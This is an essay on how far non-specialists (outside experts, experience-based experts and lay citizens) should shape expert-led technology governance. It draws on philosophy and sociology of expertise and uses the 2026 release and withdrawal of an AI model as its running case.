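# The role of non-specialists in technology governance led by experts

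## Specialists, non-specialists and deference

Technology governance means deciding which technologies people may build, sell and use, and on what conditions. Where a technology is hazardous or hard to understand, as with nuclear power, gene editing or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), governments and companies tend to leave much of this work to specialists in the field. Some critics have long objected that specialists miss things, and others that the decision belongs to everyone it affects. *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), describes the difficulty as a choice between two risks. If technical decisions go through the widest democratic process, little may get built, but if the best-qualified advisers make them, the public may refuse to accept the results.

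### A question for more than one field

For example, in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because of a large increase in its capabilities, and shared it with a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 9 June the company released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Just over a week earlier, Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). Days after the release, the US government banned foreigners from using Fable 5, a ban the Brennan Center (2026) called "chaotic", and Anthropic withdrew the model. Access returned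 on 1 July.

Should the company have released it? Several kinds of people know something that bears on the answer:

- A security researcher can test what the model does, and how hard it is to get round the safeguards.
- A lawyer can work out whether the government has the power to block it.
- An economist can estimate what a delay costs, and who pays.
- A volunteer who has looked after a widely used piece of free software for fifteen years, with no degree in computing, knows how many bug reports one person can handle in a week and how slowly users install a fix.
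- A member of the public can say how much risk they would put up with, and for what return.

Lawyers, whose contribution is easy to underrate, can identify legal problems that testing a model would not reveal. An essay for the Harvard Law Review examined the legal routes open to the government and found that the export-control rules fit poorly. According to the export-control office's own statements, "potential access" to outputs that do not exist yet is not a release under those rules. The category that would have covered model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) depended on a rule that the same office rescinded in May 2025.

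How often the model can break into a computer system is a technical question, about what is the case, while how much danger is too much is a value question, about what matters or how much risk is acceptable. The government apparently acted after Amazon reported a way round the model's safeguards, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised it for doing so without any "agreed-upon thresholds for what makes a model too dangerous to release". Better tests would not have supplied the threshold, because somebody has to choose it. At present it is hard to see who does, because the administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for the most advanced models in early August and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

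### Three kinds of non-specialist

A specialist is a person trained or employed in the technical field that a decision is about, and a non-specialist is anyone else. Both labels depend on the question. The security researcher is a specialist on what Fable 5 can do and a non-specialist on export law.

Non-specialists come in three kinds. An outside expert has recognised expertise in another field, like the lawyer and the economist. An experience-based expert has specialist knowledge from practice but no degree or post that certifies it, like the software volunteer. The term comes from Collins and Evans, who preferred it to "lay expertise" because they thought that phrase was a contradiction. They stressed that such people are found in small groups, not throughout the population. A lay citizen has no special knowledge of the subject and takes part as a member of the public.

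People who argue for including non-specialists often treat volunteers with relevant knowledge, experts from other fields and lay citizens as one group, but the arguments for including one don't carry over to the others. The reason to listen to a volunteer is that she knows something the specialists don't, which doesn't apply to lay citizens, who by definition have no special knowledge to add. The usual reason to listen to lay citizens is that they will live with the consequences, which gives an economist the same standing as everyone else. Objections are just as narrow. The objection that the public doesn't understand the technology may be a fair reason not to ask lay citizens whether the safeguards will hold, but it isn't a reason to dismiss what a lawyer says about the law.

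Collins and Evans build their theory on this separation, and accept both the rights that come from expertise and the separate rights of stakeholders (people with an interest in the outcome). In their view, scientists who speak outside their own specialism have nothing special to offer as scientists, and belong with the rest of the citizenry. A physicist's training therefore gives their opinions on AI no extra weight. The lawyer does have something special to offer, because part of the release question is a question of law. It seems sensible to ask any outside expert which part of the problem falls within their field.

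### Deference, on facts and on decisions

To defer is to adopt another person's judgement because of who they are, without checking the reasons oneself. AI researchers use the word in much the same way. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked the 17 experts it interviewed to answer from their own picture of the world and avoid deferring to the opinions of others. The request makes sense because if ten people agree, but nine of them are repeating the tenth, a listener has heard only one independent opinion.

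Still, everyone has to defer on most things, including specialists outside their own fields. Checking takes time and training, and nobody has enough of either to check drugs, bridges and the electricity grid. The American researcher Jon Miller wrote in 1983 that "We are all non attentive to a vast number of issues" (quoted in Nerlich's *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, 2017). According to Miller's survey figures from 1979, about half of US adults paid attention to one or more political issues. He warned against treating inattention as stupidity, since many people who ignore science policy are well educated and follow other things.

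People who defer to specialists risk trusting the wrong person, and they also tend not to hear about the specialists' doubts. Collins and Evans describe how scientists in the middle of a dispute keep hearing each other's counter-arguments and stay unsure. Scientists one step away get condensed accounts from journals, colleagues and the news, and they become certain sooner. A politician who asks one of these more distant scientists may come away more confident than anyone who did the work. Politicians usually have to choose whom to defer to while the specialists are still arguing.

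It also matters whether non-specialists defer on a fact or on a decision. Suppose security researchers put the chance that releasing a model leads to a serious attack within a year at one in a hundred, and two officials accept the figure without checking it. One official would accept a risk of up to one in fifty for the benefits, the other no more than one in a thousand. Both have deferred on a fact, and they will reach opposite decisions without either making a technical mistake. If they had instead asked the researchers whether to allow the release and followed the answer, they would have deferred on the decision and adopted the researchers' view of acceptable risk along with the estimate, quite possibly without noticing.

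In practice, specialists' factual estimates come mixed with value judgments. "The model isn't safe" combines an estimate of the risk with a judgment that the risk is too high. The choice of what to measure also reflects a view of what matters, since a team that tests only for hacking will have nothing to report about fraud. So a non-specialist who wants to defer only on the facts should ask for the estimate separately and ask what the specialists left out of it.

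### The deficit model

When the public opposes something that specialists favour, specialists often assume that the public lacks information. Sociologists of science call this assumption the deficit model. Nerlich separates two claims within it. One is that knowledge only needs to travel from experts to the public, as if the public had none of its own. The other is that people are sceptical because they don't know enough, so more facts will produce more support. If both were true, there would be little point in consulting non-specialists, and the right response to opposition would be to inform the public better.

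Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, named the model in a draft paper for a workshop in May 1988. He argued instead that people judge scientific advice together with the institution that gives it. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) draws on interviews with Cumbrian sheep farmers whose sales the government had restricted after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. It argues that people who disregard a scientific message are judging how the institution has behaved in the past and how it treats people like them, not simply failing to understand the message. On this account, distrust can be a reasonable conclusion from experience, and explaining the science further won't change it.

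Other research also cast doubt on the deficit model. The physicist John Ziman, writing about a British programme of 11 projects that ran from 1987 to 1990, concluded that a simple deficit model could not explain many of the results. Boston Review's *The Inflated Promise of Science Education* treats the model as a set of testable claims and concludes that they have fared badly over two decades, because science education does not reliably lead to wider support for science. The comments under Nerlich's essay include an everyday counterexample. Hardly anyone understands the science behind a weather forecast, but most people accept forecasts anyway, perhaps because they can check them so soon.

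The rejection of the deficit model went a bit too far, though. In 2004, Sturgis and Allum tested both sides' hypotheses with quantitative methods and found that knowledge clearly affects attitudes to science, but in a more complicated way than the deficit model allows. An overview of survey research in *Nature* in 1989 had already reported, tentatively, that better-informed people tended to be more positive. Nerlich reports that Martin Bauer, another researcher in the field, recalled that the book summing up the British programme left out the three projects with numerical data.

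Nerlich also looked for the scientists who were supposed to have held the model, and had trouble finding them. The source usually blamed is a 1985 Royal Society report on the public understanding of science, known as the Bodmer report. The report did call for the public to know more about science and expected better decisions to result, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". One passage does connect knowledge of science with support for basic research, so the report partly fits the model. This way of thinking certainly exists, and in 2016 *The lure of rationality* (Simis, Madden and colleagues) was still examining why it persists in science communication.

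Ignorance is one of several possible causes of disagreement, so a specialist who alleges it should be able to point to the mistake. Nor does disagreeing with specialists show that someone has noticed something they missed. Wynne (2008) argued that later readers, including Collins and Evans, had misunderstood the critique. He asked whether these disputes are about knowledge and expertise at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them. With Fable 5, one citizen may doubt that the safeguards work, while another may accept that they do and still mind that a company about to sell shares made the choice. Test results could reassure only the first.

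### The AI safety community

Much of the specialist judgement in debates about the gravest risks from AI comes from one network, the AI safety community, made up of researchers, non-profits, funders and forums concerned mainly with severe risks from advanced AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago, and to academics such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who took the ideas to a wider audience. Members work at AI companies, some universities and non-profits such as Redwood Research and Apollo Research, mostly around London and San Francisco, and some publish first on a web forum called LessWrong. Much of the non-profits' money comes from donors close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as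 possible with its resources. The best-known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is also Transformer's main funder. The community is small, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. It doesn't include everyone who tries to make AI less harmful, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* distinguishes it from parallel communities that work on well-documented, present-day harms. The meaning of the name is also disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that defining AI safety simply as any project that aims to reduce harm from AI doesn't match how people in the field think and talk.

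### Three positions and where they part

One position is that specialists should decide, because the facts are difficult and people who cannot assess them will add error and delay. Everyone else still has indirect influence through elected governments, which appoint the specialists and set their aims.

Another view is that expertise should count whether or not it is certified. Its supporters would bring in the lawyer and the software volunteer on the parts of the problem they know, but would not ask lay citizens to settle technical questions.

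Supporters of a third position argue that citizens should have a say because decisions about hazardous technologies always involve value questions, and technical training gives no one special authority on those. Specialists would supply the facts, and the people affected, or a sample of them, would help decide what to do.

The disagreement depends on five questions, and evidence can help answer all of them. The first is whether outsiders are excluded. If lawyers, economists and other outsiders already get a proper hearing in AI policy, then complaints about gatekeeping (controlling who is heard in a field, through credentials, funding, membership or social ties) are largely unfounded. The second is what outsiders know. The case for wider expertise needs real instances in which a non-specialist knew a fact that the specialists lacked and needed. The third is how well outsiders judge, because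 a person can know a great deal and still forecast badly. If specialists predict much better than other people, that is a reason to leave technical questions to them, though it would not settle how much risk to accept.

Whether involvement changes anything matters most to those who want citizens to have a say, because the members of a public panel have no say if no minister reads their report. Those who let outsiders contribute also have to separate valuable corrections from a good deal of confusion, often with little time. Filtering by credentials is quickest, but it would exclude a volunteer who has spent fifteen years reporting bugs.

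## The case for leaving technical decisions to specialists

Supporters of leaving technical decisions to specialists can admit that this will sometimes mean turning away a volunteer who was right. They think letting everyone in would do more harm, because most people who contradict specialists on a technical matter are wrong, and outsiders can't reliably pick out the exceptions. Philosophers have set out this reasoning in some detail, and in AI policy the position also draws on practical arguments about government staffing and political campaigns.

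### Why deferring can be more rational than thinking for oneself

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but he does not have time to look into them all.

Hardwig's argument concerns two people, A and B. A has done the research and has evidence for some claim. B hasn't, but has good reason to think that A did the research properly. Hardwig argues that B is rational to believe the claim too, even if B could never do the research, judge its quality or understand the result. B's reasons are odd because they are reasons to trust A and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. A chain of trust, in which B relies on C and C relies on A, therefore has to end with someone who holds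 the evidence. But if B's belief were irrational, most of what people in a modern society believe would be irrational as well. Their beliefs would also become less rational as the society learned more, since each person would have checked a smaller share of what was known.

Immanuel Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig replies that somebody who followed the rule on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs, so laypeople should not make up their own minds where expert opinion exists. They can raise objections, and an objection may even be devastating, but only people with the expert's training can tell whether it is. Laypeople will sometimes have to give up an objection that still seems good to them.

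The rule that laypeople should defer to experts is hard to accept, and Hardwig allows exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter less among peers, who can test the argument. These exceptions matter for AI because many specialists work for the companies whose products they assess.

Specialists also defer to each other. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and the team split into five groups to analyse it. Many of the authors could not have said where a given number in the paper came from. All were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if their results required it.

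However, Hardwig deals only with claims for which there can be evidence, so his argument covers deference on facts, not on decisions. To extend it to decisions, supporters of this position need a further premise, usually that elected politicians have already set the aim and specialists only choose the means. That is plausible where a law sets a dose limit for radiation workers, but much less so for Fable 5, where the specialists had no published threshold to apply.

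### Epistemic trespassing

Grundmann (2021), as quoted in *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023), attributes experts' better judgement to the evidence they have and how well they reason from it. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines expertise in much the same way and applies the definition to epistemic trespassers, who are experts in one field but pass judgement in another, where they lack the relevant evidence or skills.

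Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, who won one Nobel Prize for chemistry and another for campaigning against atomic weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure the common cold. Medical researchers tested these claims and concluded that the doses did neither. Pauling accused them of fraud and careless science, and makers of vitamin C tablets paid for his vitamin C campaign.

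Ballantyne considers three defences that a trespasser might offer, and none seems to work for Pauling. He could have said that medicine had no relevant evidence. The accusation of fraud comes close to this, but showing that a whole field's evidence is worthless usually requires learning a good deal of the field first. He could have said that chemistry alone settled the matter, but nobody can tell just from how a molecule reacts whether patients who take it get better. Or he could have said that the skills that made him a great chemist carried over to medicine.

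Ballantyne expects to hear this last defence most often, and answers it with psychological research on how skills transfer. Skills do transfer between similar tasks. In an experiment in Cincinnati, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted their aim faster than other boys when the experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target. There is much less evidence that skills transfer between distant subjects, and people can apply a familiar method where it makes no sense. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number, which one boy had reached by adding up the animals. Ballantyne also points out that people who know little about a field tend not to know how much they are missing, which would explain why trespassers are so often confident.

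He advises people to learn the other field or hold their opinions about it less firmly. He doesn't object to people investigating questions outside their field or making conditional claims. A physicist can say what would follow if the biologists are right without claiming to know that they are. He suspects that most important questions can't be answered without some trespassing, and suggests doing it alongside experts from the other field.

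Ballantyne's paper leaves out ordinary citizens, so it applies more to an economist who comments on AI than to the public. Critics have also questioned its scope. *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise, and people inside a field do have an interest in drawing its boundaries widely. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. In their view, a justified trespasser must also know how and to whom to defer, which includes taking the existing debate very seriously. Ballantyne's argument therefore seems strong against confident outsiders who haven't read the literature, but much weaker against those who have.

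### Governments short of technical staff

A more practical argument is that governments often fail at technology because they have too few specialists. Much of the evidence comes from Mittelsteadt (2023), who argues in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* that US officials defer too much to technologists but accepts that the shortage is real. He cites a survey in which 87% of federal government leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. Half of agencies reported that earlier attempts at AI programmes had failed for lack of expertise. He gives the disastrous 2013 launch of Healthcare.gov, the federal website for buying health insurance, as an example of what can go wrong.

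Some legislators say they don't know enough to regulate AI. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, said legislators "lack the necessary knowledge to set laws and guidelines" on AI, and proposed an agency with "tech-savvy personnel". The sponsor of a New Jersey bill thought it unwise for a state legislator to "overprescribe" AI policy, and wanted people with deep experience in the area to frame it.

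Most of this evidence supports hiring specialists more clearly than it supports letting them decide. Congress had already made the policy behind Healthcare.gov, and the government failed to build a working website. The survey covered the agencies' own use of AI, and its figures are three years old. Lieu's remark is more relevant, because technical details can determine whether a rule works at all. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, an essay from September 2025, Leicht thinks that if campaigners had built a movement around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4 (OpenAI's main model in 2023), or around a fixed limit on the computation used in training, its demands would already have been unworkable. An agency with technical staff can revise a limit when the limit stops tracking the danger, while a legislature may take years to do so.

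### Leicht and McCoy on a popular movement

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued against building a popular movement to press politicians for AI safety rules, a plan that was gaining support among AI safety advocates. He thinks such a movement would need simple demands that stay the same for years, while good AI rules have to change with the technology. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design because everyone can count deaths on the road, but nobody can see the risk of an AI catastrophe go up or down in that way.

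He expects that without a clear measure of success, members will drift towards related causes such as jobs, the environment and dislike of big technology companies. These would displace severe risks from AI, which the movement was built to address.

Leicht also thinks a movement would use up the field's two political assets, the credibility of its experts and public support that politicians believe is genuine. Opponents would hold the movement's wildest statements against the researchers and accuse the movement of astroturfing (presenting an organised campaign as a spontaneous one). Politicians might then discount even the support that was real. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, which Leicht attributes to their belief that the opposition was genuine. He prefers small groups that each speak for a particular constituency on a narrow issue.

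John Sherman's brief time at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, illustrates the risk to credibility. The center hired Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Sherman said he regretted the language.

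Leicht (2026), in *Seductive Salience*, extends the argument to any policy that has to be precise. Once an issue becomes prominent, he argues, the economy and the public mood affect the outcome more than the merits of the proposal do, so experts and officials should settle such policies quietly before then. He admits that the democratic objection troubles him, but answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution during their term and voters can then judge them on the record. The federal framework for advanced models is unpublished, so it doesn't give voters a record to judge.

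Alex McCoy, a progressive organiser, thinks the choice Leicht describes doesn't exist. He told Transformer that Congress will address AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the law. If the AI safety community stays out of politics, he said, "its concerns will be left out". He also argues that it can never match the industry's money and influence without allies. Leicht, interviewed for the same article, acknowledged a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else and said he had no solution. The article mentions a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. That result could support Leicht's view that a mass movement would soon shift to other issues, or McCoy's that the cause will get nowhere alone.

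McCoy's own organisation, Humans First, has since developed much as Leicht predicted, though it is only one group in its first year. The Center for AI Safety set it up and lent it money, and it launched in March 2026 as a non-partisan group with a left and a right wing. Critics called it an astroturfing operation. In April it rebranded as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, who helped organise the rally before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reported in August that the group had then turned towards opposing data centres and that McCoy had left. But McCoy was right that people would turn up anyway. More than 30 people marched through smoke and heavy rain to protest against a data centre in New Jersey in July, and those who spoke to the reporter knew little about Humans First beyond its name.

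Experimental evidence doesn't clearly favour either of them. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* tested competing political messages about AI and automation in several countries. The messages moved people's policy preferences in the expected direction but made them less likely to take political action. They also reduced support for extreme petitions, which one wouldn't expect from Leicht's account of a volatile public.

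Leicht objects to campaigns that advocates set up and steer. This objection is not a reason to ignore an economist, or a panel of citizens who have spent several weekends hearing evidence.

### Choosing between specialists who disagree

Officials who want to defer often find that the specialists disagree. Hardwig says that a layperson must then suspend belief or, if that isn't an option, settle on a view without rational grounds. An official who has to approve or block a model next week can't suspend belief for long. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can find better grounds for choosing between experts without becoming one, and examines five kinds of evidence that might help.

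One way for novices to compare experts is to watch them argue. Novices usually can't judge the technical premises, but they can see when one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. In AI this evidence is easy to get because specialists argue at length in public, although the people who argue most fluently online aren't always the ones who know most.

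Novices can also count how many other experts agree with each side. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this helps. The weight of one expert's opinion depends on a ratio: how likely the expert is to hold it if it is true, divided by how likely the expert is to hold it if it is false. Suppose a specialist would call a model dangerous 80% of the time if it were dangerous and 20% of the time if it weren't. The ratio is 4, and an official who started at even odds should now be 80% confident that the model is dangerous. For a second specialist, the ratio becomes:

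P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first believes it and it is false)

If the second specialist is equally reliable and works independently, the second ratio is also 4. The two ratios multiply to 16, and the official's confidence rises to about 94%. If the second specialist would repeat the first one's view whether or not it was true, the second ratio is 1 and the official should stay at 80%, however many more people repeat it. For a related reason, Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts, unlike non-experts, should judge the evidence in their field for themselves. The AI safety community is closely connected, so an official should give ten members who agree much less weight than ten independent specialists.

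Credentials and the opinions of other experts have a similar weakness as evidence of expertise. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, since the people who award it agree that the student has learned the methods and facts they consider basic. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that somebody can train a model, but no established body certifies people in judging whether a future model will be catastrophic.

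Information about interests is easier for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Evidence about interests helps most when only one side has something to gain, but in AI, one specialist may hold shares in a developer while another relies on a donor worried about catastrophe. A bias shared by a whole field is even harder for an outsider to spot.

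Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice who can't predict a solar eclipse can still see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. After enough correct predictions, the novice has good reason to believe that the astronomer knows something, without learning any astronomy. AI specialists also make predictions that can be checked, such as what models will be able to do in six months, and officials could record how often they are right. But nobody has a track record of predicting whether an AI system much more capable than people would escape human control. Being right about next year's models is encouraging, but the research on transfer that Ballantyne cites is a reason not to assume that the same skill applies to the question of control.

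In a young field, an official can learn something from experts' public arguments, their interests and their short-range predictions, but rather less from their credentials or how many of them agree. Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed".

A defender can answer that none of this makes the official a better judge of the technical question. Hardwig says that a patient whose doctors disagree still shouldn't attempt a diagnosis. Even a novice who picks the lesser of two experts will usually do better than a novice working alone. The government could also employ its own specialists, with no stake in the companies or the campaigns, to question the others. These are good answers, but a non-specialist still has to decide which specialists to hire.

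### Specialists outside their own fields

Computer scientists who work on AI are also non-specialists on many of its effects, and they too make claims outside their expertise. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing system for powerful models. Later that month, Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study the idea. Knowing how to build a model doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a licensing system would survive a court challenge, or how many small companies it would keep out of the market. Mittelsteadt, who found US advisory bodies on AI full of technologists, quotes the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI experts are not the real experts on the technology's broader implications.

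Ballantyne calls questions of this kind hybridized, because a good answer needs evidence or skills from more than one field. Whether AI will put accountants out of work is an example. A computer scientist can estimate which of an accountant's tasks a model can do, and at what cost. Whether firms will then employ fewer accountants also depends on how much more accounting their clients would buy at a lower price, which is a question for economists. A computer scientist who forecasts mass unemployment from a model's test scores alone is going beyond their own expertise, roughly as Pauling did.

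Defenders of leaving technical decisions to specialists reply that this objection applies to specialists who ignore the principle, not to the principle itself. Labour economists are the specialists on jobs, and lawyers are the specialists on law. Computer scientists can keep to conditional claims, such as that certain jobs will go first if employers replace people whenever a model is cheaper, and leave economists to say whether employers behave like that.

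That saves the principle but changes what it recommends. Hardly any large decision about AI falls within one field, so leaving it to specialists would mean leaving it to a group of computer scientists, economists and lawyers who mostly can't check each other's work. They would have to trust one another, as the 99 physicists did. But the physicists were all trying to measure the same thing, while these specialists would be answering different questions, and somebody would have to weigh the lawyer's answer against the economist's. A defender of the principle can give that job to elected officials, who are non-specialists in nearly all the fields involved.

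## The case for recognising expertise outside the credentialed field

Like Hardwig, Collins and Evans want experts to settle technical questions, but they define the group of experts differently. In their theory, people become experts through experience, and a certificate is neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, a volunteer who has maintained free software for fifteen years may belong in a technical discussion that a Nobel-winning chemist should stay out of.

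### Three waves

By 2002, sociologists of science had spent about thirty years arguing that science is a more ordinary activity than people had thought. Collins and Evans therefore asked why anyone should value scientists' advice more than a neighbour's if scientists have no special access to the truth. They answered that people who have worked on a problem for years know things about it that others don't, whatever philosophers decide about truth.

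In "The Third Wave of Science Studies", Harry Collins and Robert Evans set out their argument as a history of their field in three waves, and admit that they "simplify outrageously". In the First Wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, social scientists mostly tried to explain why science was so successful. A good scientific training entitled people to speak with authority on their own field and often on others, and decisions came from the top down.

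The Second Wave began in the early 1970s. Sociologists studied scientific disputes closely and found that experiments and theories alone didn't end them, because social and sometimes political influences also mattered. After that it was harder to defend leaving decisions to a few qualified advisers meeting in private. Collins and Evans call this the problem of legitimacy, and they think the Second Wave solved it by showing that people who weren't certified experts also had something to contribute.

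The Second Wave of science studies gave no reason to stop widening participation in technical decisions. Collins and Evans call this the problem of extension. If experts differ from everyone else only in being labelled experts, there are no grounds for excluding anyone who wants to help settle a technical question. Some sociologists held that experts can be identified only after a dispute is over, but a minister may have to decide before then.

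The Third Wave is Collins and Evans's own proposal. It keeps the findings of the Second Wave but restores a boundary between experts and others. The First Wave drew that boundary between certified scientists and the public. Collins and Evans draw it between people who have relevant specialist experience and people who don't, regardless of certificates.

Collins and Evans base their main argument for moving the boundary of expertise on how scientists already treat one another. In a live dispute in physics, perhaps a dozen people count as full participants because they have done the relevant experiments or worked on the relevant theories, while thousands of other physicists with the same doctorates don't. Since experience separates the dozen from the thousands, Collins and Evans see no reason to exclude someone who has the experience but no doctorate.

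Collins and Evans's argument shows that a doctorate isn't enough to make someone an expert, but one might still be necessary, and in gravitational-wave physics it more or less is. To show that people can be experts without a doctorate, they need cases of uncertified people with the relevant knowledge. Their main case is the Cumbrian sheep farmers Wynne studied, whom they reclassify as experts without certificates.

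The new boundary also excludes most scientists from most technical debates, since they count as ordinary citizens outside their own specialism. Collins and Evans think that scientists' confidence about distant fields often rests on a myth about how science works. If 500 scientists signed a letter about the dangers of AI and 20 of them worked on the subject, the letter's technical weight would come from those 20.

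People with a stake in the decision can exercise their political rights through a vote, a survey or a lawyer, but experts have to take part in person because nobody else can use their skills for them.

### Three levels of expertise

Collins and Evans distinguish three levels of expertise, using their own fieldwork as the model:

- **No expertise** is what a sociologist has on the first day in a physics laboratory. It isn't enough to hold a useful conversation with the physicists or to analyse what they do.
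- **Interactional expertise** is enough command of a field's language to discuss it competently with the people who practise it, without being able to do the work. Collins reached this level after years among gravitational-wave physicists. He could not do their calculations or help to build their equipment.
- **Contributory expertise** is enough skill to add to the work of the field. The physicists who design the detectors have it, and so does a volunteer who finds and fixes faults in a piece of software.

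Experience alone doesn't make someone an expert. Collins and Evans point out that a person may have spent many mornings lying in bed without becoming an expert at it, because anyone could do it just as well without practice.

Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that a person who spends long enough talking with practitioners can learn to understand their practice well enough to make technical judgements as good as theirs. They call this interactional expertise. Their example is a heated argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build very large gravitational-wave detectors. Collins said that Barish could not build the 100-million-dollar machines with confidence until physicists had done more basic research on noise. Collins had taken the argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he understood it well enough to press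 it against Barish.

The idea is useful in practice when two groups of experts need to combine what they know. According to Collins and Evans, only one group has to learn the other's language, and that group is responsible for combining the knowledge properly. If neither group can do this, they need an intermediary. A lawyer who drafts rules for AI developers doesn't have to be able to train a model, but somebody involved has to understand both the lawyer and the engineers, or the rules may regulate something the engineers don't do.

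The term "interactional expertise" is easy to abuse, since anyone who has read a few papers could claim it. In 2015 Collins and Evans warned against a "lite" version, in which people use the term to justify joining a technical debate without separate evidence that they have the expertise. Collins tried to get such evidence of his own expertise.

### Collins's attempts to pass as a physicist

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes two tests. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins, who is not a physicist, and a second physicist in the field each answered in writing. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist. UPI's *Faking it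 for physicists* (2006) reported that Collins had been studying these scientists for more than 30 years.

By 2015 Collins was spending much less time with the physicists, and he wanted to know how far his understanding had faded. A physicist wrote eight new questions, such as whether a single detector could locate the source of a continuous signal. This time other people answered them as well as Collins, and several groups marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The highest possible score was 32.

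| Who answered | Score from gravitational-wave physicists | Score from social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists (3) | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department (3) | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work (2) | 17 | 19 |

When specialists marked the answers, Collins scored nearly as well as the specialists. The astronomers worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, yet they scored only slightly higher than the social scientists. One astronomer had relied on seminars, committee papers and popular science articles. The groups were tiny, but the result is direct evidence for the claim that scientists have little special authority outside their own specialism.

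In the right-hand column, however, social scientists new to the subject gave everyone roughly the same score, and Collins concludes that the public are very easy to fool. Two physicists from unrelated specialisms didn't do much better as markers, and one gave close to random scores. Uncertified expertise may therefore be real, but people outside the field have trouble recognising it, so a minister who stops using degrees to choose advisers will need another way to judge them.

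The tests have other limits. Collins was testing his own theory, so he had a stake in the result. Written answers can show that someone understands a field, but not that they could discover anything new in it. He also needed an extraordinary amount of contact with these physicists to reach that understanding. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with them than with any other group, including fellow sociologists.

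Collins's knowledge also went out of date. One question was about what noise a detector would avoid by being underground, and he was sure the physicists had got it wrong. After many inquiries he found that his explanation had been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since changed their minds. The knowledge of an outsider who learned about AI in 2023 and then lost touch would probably have gone out of date much faster.

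Collins thinks another loss is harder to repair. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that looked like a major discovery. Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility in the field had fallen so low. Knowing whom to ignore takes years of acquaintance with a field, and an outsider can't learn it from the published papers alone. But ignoring someone is also a convenient way for a field to avoid an unwelcome argument, and an outsider who sees that someone is ignored can't tell whether the reason is poor credibility or an unwelcome argument.

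Few outside experts in AI policy would pass a test like this one, but most of them don't need to. An economist who advises on AI contributes economics. She needs to know enough about AI to apply her economics to the right facts, and an engineer can correct her on the rest.

### When fewer people should judge

Collins and Evans consider it a strength of their theory that it sometimes calls for less public involvement. In July 1984 the British electricity board crashed a train into a flask for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of an audience and television cameras. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that anyone not convinced by this wouldn't be convinced by anything. But there were no rails beyond the point of impact, and the flask's wagon had no wheels. Other experts pointed out that a rail could have pierced the flask, and that wheels digging into the ground could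 have worsened the impact.

In December that year, US government agencies crashed an airliner full of dummies to test a fuel that was supposed to reduce fires. Viewers saw a huge fire and newspapers called the fuel a failure. Specialists noticed that the crash was more severe than planned, that a good deal of fuel had not burned, and that some passengers could have escaped.
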